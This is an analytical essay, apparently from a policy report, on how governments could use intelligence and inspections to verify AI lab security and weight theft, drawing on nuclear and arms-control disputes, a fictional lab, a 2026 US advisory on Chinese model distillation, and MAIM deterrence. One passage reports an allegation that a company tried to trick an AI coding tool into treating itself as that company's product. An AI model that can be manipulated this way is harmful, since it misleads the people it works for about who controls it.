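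In February 1993 the agency formally asked to inspect both sites. North Korea refused, insisting that they were military. The agency's board then met in closed session, saw the pictures and agreed without a vote to call for access. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

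The pictures were persuasive partly because they supported what the agency had found in its own samples. Even a board member who distrusted the government that supplied the pictures still had to explain the samples. Sharing the pictures also revealed fairly little, since North Korea's landscaping suggests that it already expected to be watched from above. But the agency had to name the two sites in its request, and so revealed exactly which places it suspected. North Korea never let the inspectors in, so the tip led to a finding of non-compliance but not to the samples from those sites that could have settled the question.

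Inspectors at an AI lab would have less evidence to look for than nuclear inspectors do. According to Blix, producing a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is hard to hide. Copying model weights might leave only a few log entries, which a thief or an embarrassed manager could delete.

### Iran: evidence the accused could not keep

The IAEA later received documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Agence France-Presse reported that they allegedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Tehran. The governments that supplied the documents did not let the agency show them to Iran until 15 February 2008, days before it was due to complete a report on the country. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, complained that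 the agency should have shown Iran the documents two or three years earlier.

By May 2008 the IAEA had presented Iran with 18 documents, according to the New York Times article *Nuclear Agency Accuses Iran of Willful Lack of Cooperation* (2008). But ElBaradei acknowledged in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008) that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. According to Iran's account in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, its experts took notes from a slide presentation and reviewed the material in three days.

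Iran called the documents forgeries. By September it had conceded that some of the names in them were correct, but it still said all the documents were fake and asked for originals or copies. ElBaradei urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. Iranian officials accused Washington of interfering with the agency's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear questions on Iran unresolved*.

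Iran might have stalled even if it had received copies. ElBaradei said it had also failed to provide all the records, interviews and explanations that the agency wanted. Still, the restriction gave Iran a reasonable complaint and made the documents harder to test, because the agency was asking Iran to identify which parts were false without letting it study them properly.

The agency also faced the opposite accusation in 2009, when some member states alleged that it was withholding information about Iran from its own board. ElBaradei called the claims politically motivated and baseless. IAEA (2009) said that the director general's reports had described all the outside information that the agency had checked and had permission to share with Iran. An agency that accepts secret information will always have trouble proving that it isn't withholding too much of it.

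If the story about the laptop is true, its suppliers had good reason to be careful. A complete document can contain dates, file names or wording that only a few people ever saw, and Iran's security services would have looked for those details.

### A panel of experts

An independent panel could examine evidence that the accused state isn't allowed to see. Daley proposes such a panel for a different purpose, testing claims about how well monitoring methods work. Its members would be experts who have security clearances or whom both sides trust. They would protect the methods but publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

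A verifier could show a similar panel its evidence about a particular lab. If the panel reported that the chance of a theft was between 60 and 80 per cent, other governments would learn more than they would from the word "insecure", and the estimate would come from people who had seen the evidence. Choosing the members would be difficult. An expert from the host state might feel obliged, or be pressured, to report what the panel had seen. Without such an expert, the host state has little reason to accept the result. Daley concedes that a panel can't create shared assurance if the parties don't trust it.

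### One insider at Halden AI

These options look worse when the evidence comes from one person. Suppose Halden AI, the fictional lab in Norland, has 2,000 employees. One of its engineers secretly tells the verifier that a thief copied Halden's unpublished weights through a backup server in the spring, and that managers have concealed the theft. Only 12 people at Halden know about the theft, and only four of them know about the server.

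| Way of sharing | What the verifier would reveal | What Halden could infer | Who might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion alone | Halden has probably lost its weights | If the source is an insider, it is one of 12 people | Governments that already trust the verifier |
| Report without sensitive details | The thief used a backup server | One of four people | Few others, since they can't check it |
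| Open sources | Halden is suddenly advertising for investigators | Almost nothing | Anyone, but the adverts don't prove a theft |
| Briefing to allies | The full report without the engineer's name | Nothing, unless an ally leaks it | A few allies |
| Confidential filing | The full report, to a few officials | Nothing, unless someone leaks or steals it | States that trust the body, if one existed |
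| Expert panel | The report and the engineer's past reliability | Nothing, unless a member talks | States that trust the members, probably not Norland |
| Tip to inspectors | Which server to examine | One of four people, once inspectors ask for it | Most governments, if the inspectors find traces |

Norland's security service would want to know where the verifier got its information. It might think an insider at Halden and a source close to the thief were equally likely. If the verifier revealed only the theft, each of the 12 employees would have about a 4 per cent chance of being the source. If it also mentioned the backup server, the chance would be about 12 per cent for each of the four. No fair court would convict anyone on those odds, but a security service could watch or question all four, including the engineer, without waiting for proof.

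A claim about the size of Halden's new data centre would not expose anyone, because satellites, builders and neighbours could all have supplied it. Facts about access to the weights are riskier to share because good security restricts who knows them. If Halden cut the group that knew about the server from four people to two, the same claim would make the engineer one of two suspects instead of one of four. Halden may also keep records of who opened which file. Intelligence from machines has the same weakness, because if a fact is stored on only one system, the lab knows which system to search for an intruder.

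The verifier could wait to share its conclusion until more people know about the theft. If Halden told 300 employees about it while changing their passwords, anyone judging from the bare conclusion would put the probability that a given employee was the source at less than 0.2 per cent. But the thief could use or sell the weights while the verifier waited.

If inspectors had access to Halden, they could ask for the records of 20 servers, including the important one. The request would reveal much less about the tip, but Norland would have to expose more of the lab and might refuse. The verifier could also look for the stolen weights in the thief's possession and cite those instead, although this might endanger a source there.

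Until it has other evidence, the verifier would probably do best to brief two or three close allies without mentioning the server. Before going further, it could offer to help the engineer leave Norland. A sudden departure would end the reports and might show Halden who had talked, but the engineer would be harder for Norland's police to reach.

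## What happens when the accused state disputes the judgment?

Suppose the verifier announces that a thief has copied Halden's weights, and Norland denies it. Norland would probably deny the charge whether or not it was true, so other governments will want evidence, but Norland may have little to give them.

### Why a false charge is hard to refute

Norland cannot prove that a theft never happened. It could offer Halden's access logs, but a skilled intruder would have cleaned them. It could also invite auditors trusted by everyone. Suppose these auditors would find traces of a intrusion at half of all compromised labs and raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of sound ones. In the earlier example, the verifier put the chance of compromise at 77 per cent after one sign. A clean audit would lower that only to 64 per cent, and Halden would have shown outsiders what it records and fails to record.

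An accusation of weak defences is easier to answer, because Halden can let an outside team attack its defences and publish the result. But a detailed report would also help a thief.

Detail also helps the accused. If the verifier names a backup server and a month, Norland may be able to show that the server held no weights that month. It has no similar way to rebut the bare claim that Halden is insecure. But the server and the month could also lead Norland's security service to the verifier's engineer. A verifier that protects its source by withholding such details may therefore make a charge that even an innocent state can't refute. A guilty state can also complain that it can't answer the charge, as Iran did about documents it was not allowed to keep.

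The verifier would also have trouble proving its accusation. It can seldom show how it knows, someone else has the stolen copy, and everyone can see that it gains from embarrassing a rival. Both governments could believe what they say and still be unable to convince each other.

### Who has to prove it?

International courts generally expect the state that asserts a fact to prove it. In its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had to decide how this rule applies when the evidence is on the other state's territory. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing dozens of sailors, and Britain could not go ashore to investigate. The court kept the burden of proof on Britain but let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Because Albania had watched that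 coast closely, the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships.

Britain also alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The court rejected this because such a serious charge needed more certainty than Britain's evidence provided. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it went further and required "fully conclusive" evidence for the most serious charges. It has never set a single standard for less serious ones.

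In *Corfu Channel*, the court also asked Britain for naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. By the same reasoning, Norland's refusal to open Halden's logs should count for little against it, because even a state with a sound lab has good reasons to refuse.

In accusations about hacking, people often use the word "attribution" for two different questions. Investigators ask who carried out an operation, while lawyers ask whether a state is responsible for it. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Knowing about their conduct is not enough to make the state responsible for it.

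Governments have not agreed how much proof an accusation needs. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, said that accusations of wrongful cyber acts by states "should be substantiated", but it did not say how fully or to whom. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds. Britain's attorney general took the same position in 2018. That position suits governments with strong intelligence services, which can accuse others without exposing their sources. Governments with weaker services have more reason to want the evidence disclosed. A court could impose a standard of proof, but states rarely take such disputes to court, partly because they would have to disclose how they know.

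A charge of poor lab security has even less basis in law. Without a treaty, no clear rule requires a state to protect its AI companies' model weights from theft, so the accused state could admit every fact and still deny breaking the law.

### A radar in the wrong place

Arms control disputes are a better guide than court cases to how an argument over a lab might go. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not easily help defend the interior. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

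The United States raised it that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, the forum the 1972 agreements had provided for discussing doubts about compliance. The commission met in private at least twice a year, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. It had already dealt with several complaints. In 1973 the Americans had asked about new Soviet silos with an unfamiliar design. The Soviets replied that these were for launch crews and equipment, not missiles, and American analysts came to agree as they saw more of the silos. The Soviets had complained about shelters over American silos, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. Neither dispute required a public admission of wrongdoing.

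Private talks did not resolve the dispute over Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans answered that it looked like known Soviet early-warning radars and faced the wrong way for space tracking. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later his administration called it a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site in September 1987 and halted construction the next month. The United States then refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone.

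In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and said the country's leaders had taken years to learn the whole truth. The American case had rested on the radar's location and direction since 1983, and neither had changed by 1989. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government now wanted better relations and an arms treaty more than it wanted the radar. A verifier that is right about a lab may also have to wait until the host state has a reason to agree.

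### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees had described yellow droplets falling from the sky, followed by sickness and death. An American laboratory had found the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The Soviet government denied the accusations.

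Outside scientists could examine the yellow spots, which they cannot do with most intelligence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, a specialist in bees, and several colleagues found that the spots were largely pollen that bees had digested. In 1984 they went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of droppings from wild honeybees. British government scientists found none of the toxins in their own samples, and the US Army's laboratory could not reproduce the original result. When American investigators interviewed refugees again, many of the accounts proved unreliable.

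The US government has never formally withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still defend it, arguing that bee droppings don't explain the illnesses. Most scientists who have studied the evidence reject the charge. They could undermine it without proving that no attack had taken place, because once they found an innocent explanation for the physical evidence, the accusers had only testimony left, which was much weaker on its own.

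An AI lab accused of losing its weights could get similar help only if the accuser released something to examine. Outside researchers could test a suspicious model against the lab's own if they had access to both, but they could not check an announcement that an unnamed source had reported a theft.

### The missile that Russia measured for itself

The third dispute was about the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States told Russia privately in 2013 that it suspected a violation and said so publicly in July 2014, but did not name the missile. Russia complained that the charge was too vague to answer. Late in 2017 an American official identified the missile as the 9M729.

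Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, did not explain how Russia had allegedly cheated until November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a banned mobile weapon.

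By then Russia acknowledged that the missile existed, but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers and journalists. American and other NATO officials stayed away, since nobody can tell a missile's range from the outside of its canister. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States left the treaty that August, and the two governments never agreed on the facts.

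Releasing the details in stages did persuade American allies. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that it could independently confirm the missile's development, and NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding the following month. Better evidence about the range may have come from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at their country, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that figure is right, the range Russia gave was wrong, though Ukraine has an interest in making the claim.

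| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Yellow rain | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accuser showed | Location, direction and appearance | Testimony and a few samples | A name after four years, test methods after five |
| What the accused said | It tracks objects in space | No attacks took place | The range is 480 kilometres |
| What settled it | A Soviet admission after six years | Outside scientists, for most observers | Nothing before the treaty ended |

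An AI lab most closely resembles the missile. The disputed fact is hidden inside, and the accused state controls any demonstration. A tour would prove little about who can copy the weights, just as showing the canister proved little about the missile's range.

### The case against six Chinese companies

The fullest public accusation that American intelligence agencies have made against Chinese AI companies concerns distillation from American models. It does not cover how well Chinese labs protect their own models, but it shows how Washington presents such a case and how Beijing replies.

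The charge grew in stages, as the missile charge had. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation early in 2026, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

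The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It says they took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, and that distillation was central to building their own. It alleges that they hid behind resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It also alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

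The agencies make many claims but publish little evidence for them. DeepSeek's entry lists 12 American models and nine kinds of capability, but it cites only DeepSeek's own technical report, for a $5.6 million training cost that the agencies call misleading. The entry includes no account records or sample exchanges. Server logs from the American companies would show what someone asked and received, but not which model the answers were used to train. To establish that, the agencies would have needed a watermark, a telling resemblance or a source closer to the Chinese companies, and they don't say which they had.

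The entry also contains a mistake that an accused company could have used to dispute it. It says that DeepSeek copied the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out later, in August and September 2025. The original R1 had appeared in January, before most of the models on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or got the period wrong. The error doesn't disprove the charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately, but readers who can't see the underlying evidence have to judge the agencies' care by the parts they can check.

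The advisory's only claim about the Chinese government's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies were using the intelligence community's standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The companies' conduct would be China's own under international law if China had instructed, directed or controlled it, but awareness is not enough. The United States could cite *Corfu Channel* to argue that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But governments disagree about how far this duty applies online, and breaking a company's terms of use does not obviously violate another state's rights.

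### China's answer

China replied the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and said China's progress in AI came from self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports that Mao also credited open cooperation and called on the two countries to work together. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges politically motivated, according to *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

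Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao's answer addressed neither the allegations against particular companies nor the account of how they had disguised their requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer ABC News' request for comment, which came from the Associated Press.

This silence is only weak evidence of guilt. A company that had copied nothing could hardly prove it without opening its training data, which rivals would want to see and which might reveal unrelated legal problems. A foreign ministry may also prefer a general denial because a detailed one invites further questions. But a company with a strong defence could have challenged an unusually specific list of accusations, including some impossible dates. None is known to have done so in the first days, which counts slightly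 against them.

Direct contact between the accused companies and their critics was already difficult. In July, several Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The advisers arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models.

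The two governments kept talking. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that they had held a first discussion of AI during trade talks that month. Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By 11 November, Bessent was saying that it had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

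The incident channel could one day let one government ask the other about something odd in AI before either has taken a public position, as the Standing Consultative Commission did for missiles. But it lacks the commission's main advantage, which was that American and Soviet officials were discussing compliance with a text both had signed. China and the United States have no agreed rule on distillation or lab security against which to judge a complaint.

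### A report with a secret annex

Congress added its own accusation on 20 November. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China said that it and the Homeland Security Committee had investigated how American companies came to use Chinese models, where those models came from and whether their makers had copied American ones. This report does not assess security at Chinese labs either.

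One of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's report is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) traces the report's conclusions to hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The committee names the September advisory among its sources, so the finding is not independent confirmation of that advisory. The classified briefings may have added new evidence, or the agencies behind the advisory may have repeated the same evidence in them.

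The report also has a classified annex. Members of Congress with access can weigh its contents, but the accused companies can't respond to it, and other readers can't tell whether it contains decisive proof or just a few sensitive names. Those readers should therefore not trust the public findings more just because the annex exists.

The public evidence includes Chinese military procurement notices that asked for DeepSeek's model at a cyber training facility and for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS. China would find it hard to dismiss the notices as American inventions if outsiders can find them for themselves. But the notices record only what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a real operation that used the models.

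The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Such visits are weak evidence that the Chinese state has special access to a lab, since the visitors may equally have been ordinary customers. By publishing the month of the latest visit, the committees also revealed to Zhipu and the unit that someone had been tracking the visits.

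### From a quiet word to sanctions

A verifier does not need the same certainty for every response. If p is the chance that its charge is true, B is what it gains by responding to a true charge, and C is what it loses by responding to a false one, it should respond when

p > C / (B + C)

A mistaken private warning does little harm, so even a modest suspicion can justify one. Sanctions on an innocent company do lasting damage, and the accused state may retaliate. The gains and losses below are invented.

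| Response | Gain if true, loss if false | Chance needed | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 9, 1 | 10% | One credible report |
| Request for clarification | 8, 2 | 20% | A specific observation that the host can explain |
| Challenge inspection | 30, 20 | 40% | A place to look, and traces that inspectors could find there |
| Public accusation | 20, 30 | 60% | Facts that outsiders can check, or other states' own confirmation |
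| Sanctions | 20, 80 | 80% | Several independent sources that survive the accused's reply |

The 77 per cent chance of compromise in the earlier example would justify every step except sanctions. But with more frequent false alarms, the chance fell to 53 per cent, which would not justify even a public accusation. A verifier who cannot rule out either figure should begin with the steps that might narrow the range between them.

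A private warning is most suitable when the verifier mainly wants the lab to repair its defences, and less so when it needs proof, because a guilty lab may use the notice to remove evidence. The verifier may also lose a source by giving the warning, and it should weigh that risk whether or not the charge is true. A request for clarification goes further because it asks for an answer. The American query about Soviet silos is a good model. The Americans described what they had seen, heard an explanation and kept watching to check whether it matched what the Soviets did.

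A state that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at short notice only if a treaty allows it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, and it divides the burden of proof between the two sides. The accuser has to specify its concern, and three-quarters of the convention's executive council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive. Once inspectors arrive, the accused has to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it may cover sensitive equipment and limit access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 28 years. A government that requests one and finds nothing will look foolish, and may have revealed what it knew to the other side. At an AI lab, inspectors would probably find nothing even if the charge were true.

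American officials went through most of these steps in a recent case involving AI chips. In 2024 they began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, several of its affiliates and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba because of a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion had happened. Investigators had the cooperation of Singapore's government and were looking for objects that can be counted, two advantages they would lack with a Chinese lab.

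The sanctions over Leon Ding's theft from Google rested on stronger evidence. On 19 October, nine months after the jury's verdict, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Ding, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Prosecutors had presented their evidence in open court, where Ding's lawyers could challenge it, although the jury judged Ding, not the sanctioned entities.

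Even so, Beijing objected to the sanctions at once, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry referring to the "so-called" issue of trade-secret theft. If a criminal conviction in an American court doesn't persuade China, no intelligence report is likely to. The realistic audience for the evidence is the governments whose cooperation would make sanctions effective.

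The same ministry statement protested against an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI products, and urged Washington to use the new AI dialogue. The order needs less proof than the sanctions, because a government may stop using a product it distrusts without proving that anyone did wrong. Likewise, a verifier that sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival lab is insecure can keep its own secrets away from that lab, well before it could justify punishing anyone.

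Before sending even a private warning, the verifier should write down which answers would lead it to drop the charge. The Soviets had such an answer about their silos, and the Americans eventually accepted it. If analysts can't think of any reply from Norland that would change their minds, asking for one will only give Norland time to look for the source.

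## Could an AI agreement rely on intelligence without inspection?

A treaty on lab security would give the verifier and Norland an agreed rule to argue about, which Washington and Beijing lacked when they quarrelled over distillation. They would also need a way to check compliance. Researchers have suggested several for AI agreements, with quite different roles for intelligence agencies.

### What the proposals ask of intelligence

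Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. Three of the others are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last two are whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify an agreement by itself if states built it fully. But much of the technical equipment doesn't exist yet, and a host state would have to let foreigners install it. A verifier can spy without new hardware or anyone's consent, though nobody knows how well this would work.

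*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop work towards AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Article X borrows the language of the ABM Treaty to protect national technical means. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort based on their own intelligence services. The draft doesn't require governments to spy, because Scher and colleagues expect them all to have strong reasons to do so anyway.

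The drafters don't think national technical means would be enough, so the draft agreement also offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Unless the final text took away the accused state's vote, either country could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring a three-quarters vote of its council to stop an inspection.

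Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate that relies less on accusations. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly in computing use would automatically give inspectors the right to visit. They chose automatic triggers because governments seldom request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. Treaty protection for satellites and other national technical means would support the network. But the inspectorate might have trouble hiring, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

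### When the rule is about security

These proposals mostly check how states use computing power. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirm that test results come from the right model. They discuss the security of model weights as an aid to verification, because if the weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors who watch that data centre can monitor every running copy of the model.

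A rule about security would be harder to check than a ban on certain training runs. A forbidden training run needs a large building full of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a thief can carry a copy of the weights on a few disks. An alarm triggered by unusual computing would probably miss the copying.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence are also better suited to detecting secret training runs than security flaws. They rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep quiet. A secret training run needs such a group, but a backup server can be left open without any conspiracy, and the staff may not even know about it.

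The threat of exposure also works less well for stolen weights than for hidden training runs. A government that hides a training run knows it is cheating and may stop if it expects to get caught, but a lab that doesn't know its weights were stolen can't report the theft, however severe the penalty for silence. Penalties can still persuade a lab to install better defences or report the thefts it discovers.

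Negotiators could reduce these difficulties by basing the rule on physical equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry text answers to users but is too slow for the chips to join a training run spread over several sites. It would also slow theft, because copying out a terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days. An inspector could examine the connection far more easily than judge whether a lab is "secure", although a slow connection would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a disk.

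### Could mutual spying keep the peace?

Some strategists see a use for intelligence even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger its rivals as well as itself. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, perhaps first by covertly spoiling a training run and in the extreme by attacking data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to attempt the project.

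The name MAIM recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act first and so has to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the arrangement stabilises a rivalry by keeping each side's projects visible and vulnerable to the other. A government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst, even when the rival is still some way from a breakthrough and there is no need to panic.

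A commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers questions whether the United States and China could see each other's AI progress well enough. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage a project meant only to provide a national cloud service. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, as it may have done with DeepSeek. China would also have a reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced. Arnold thinks a breakthrough could come too quickly for either side to confirm it, so each might strike early for fear that the other was about to strike.

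Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a dangerous project in a given year. Spies would notice 80 per cent of such projects, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless years. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be genuine. A government might still attack if it thought that stopping a real threat was worth ten times what it would lose by sabotaging a harmless project. Under the rule for choosing between a private warning and sanctions, it would then act on any probability above about 9 per cent. A government that feared superintelligence more would attack on weaker evidence.

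RAND researchers raised similar objections, which Mazarr, one of the researchers, restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack isn't credible. The researchers feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so there would be no single moment when a state had to strike or submit.

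Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to discuss limits, begin with mild sabotage and eventually add verification to espionage. They also say that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

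MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticizes the original proposal for not defining its red line precisely, but notes that Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

The reply is right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals any easier to see. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage has put its credibility at stake, so it may feel obliged to act on a doubtful report that it could otherwise have kept investigating. The American power grid is also an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice if it failed, while fully automated research could go on inside a data centre without any visible sign.

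### Would better security blind the rivals?

Hendrycks and Khoja base part of their case on the labs' weak security. They wrote in September 2025 that most labs were "remarkably lax" and that well-resourced states could therefore obtain their information. Labs that meet RAND's higher security levels would block much of this spying, and American companies spent 2026 trying to improve their defences.

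Even with good security, a satellite could still see a large data centre and the heat it gives off. But automated research, the suggested red line, happens on the computers inside. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing if a capable state wanted to hide it. A data centre running automated research might look much like one running customer-service chatbots. With better security, a rival could therefore still find its target but would be much less able to tell when it had a reason to attack.

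Tighter lab security would also remove some of the milder forms of sabotage. An agency that can't get into a lab's network can't covertly spoil a training run, and may have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the building. Hendrycks and Khoja anticipate part of this problem, and advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate, they would take that as showing hostile intent.

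That advice conflicts with the need to protect model weights from theft, because a lab can't easily let a rival's spies in while keeping thieves out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's wider strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, which is hard if models are easy to steal.

Mazarr's alternative has a milder version of the same conflict. Under it, a country would promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, gather better intelligence about them, and protect its own more strongly, including by hiding and dispersing parts of its AI infrastructure. If both countries did this, each would be trying to learn more about the other's projects while hiding more of its own. That matters less than it would under MAIM, because neither side would be planning to attack based on what it learned. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic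 Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look for stability in a more resilient AI industry.

A state could keep spies out and still reassure its rival by volunteering information. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for this when they suggest adding location checks and data-centre inspections. But the rival might not be satisfied, because the host state would choose what to reveal.

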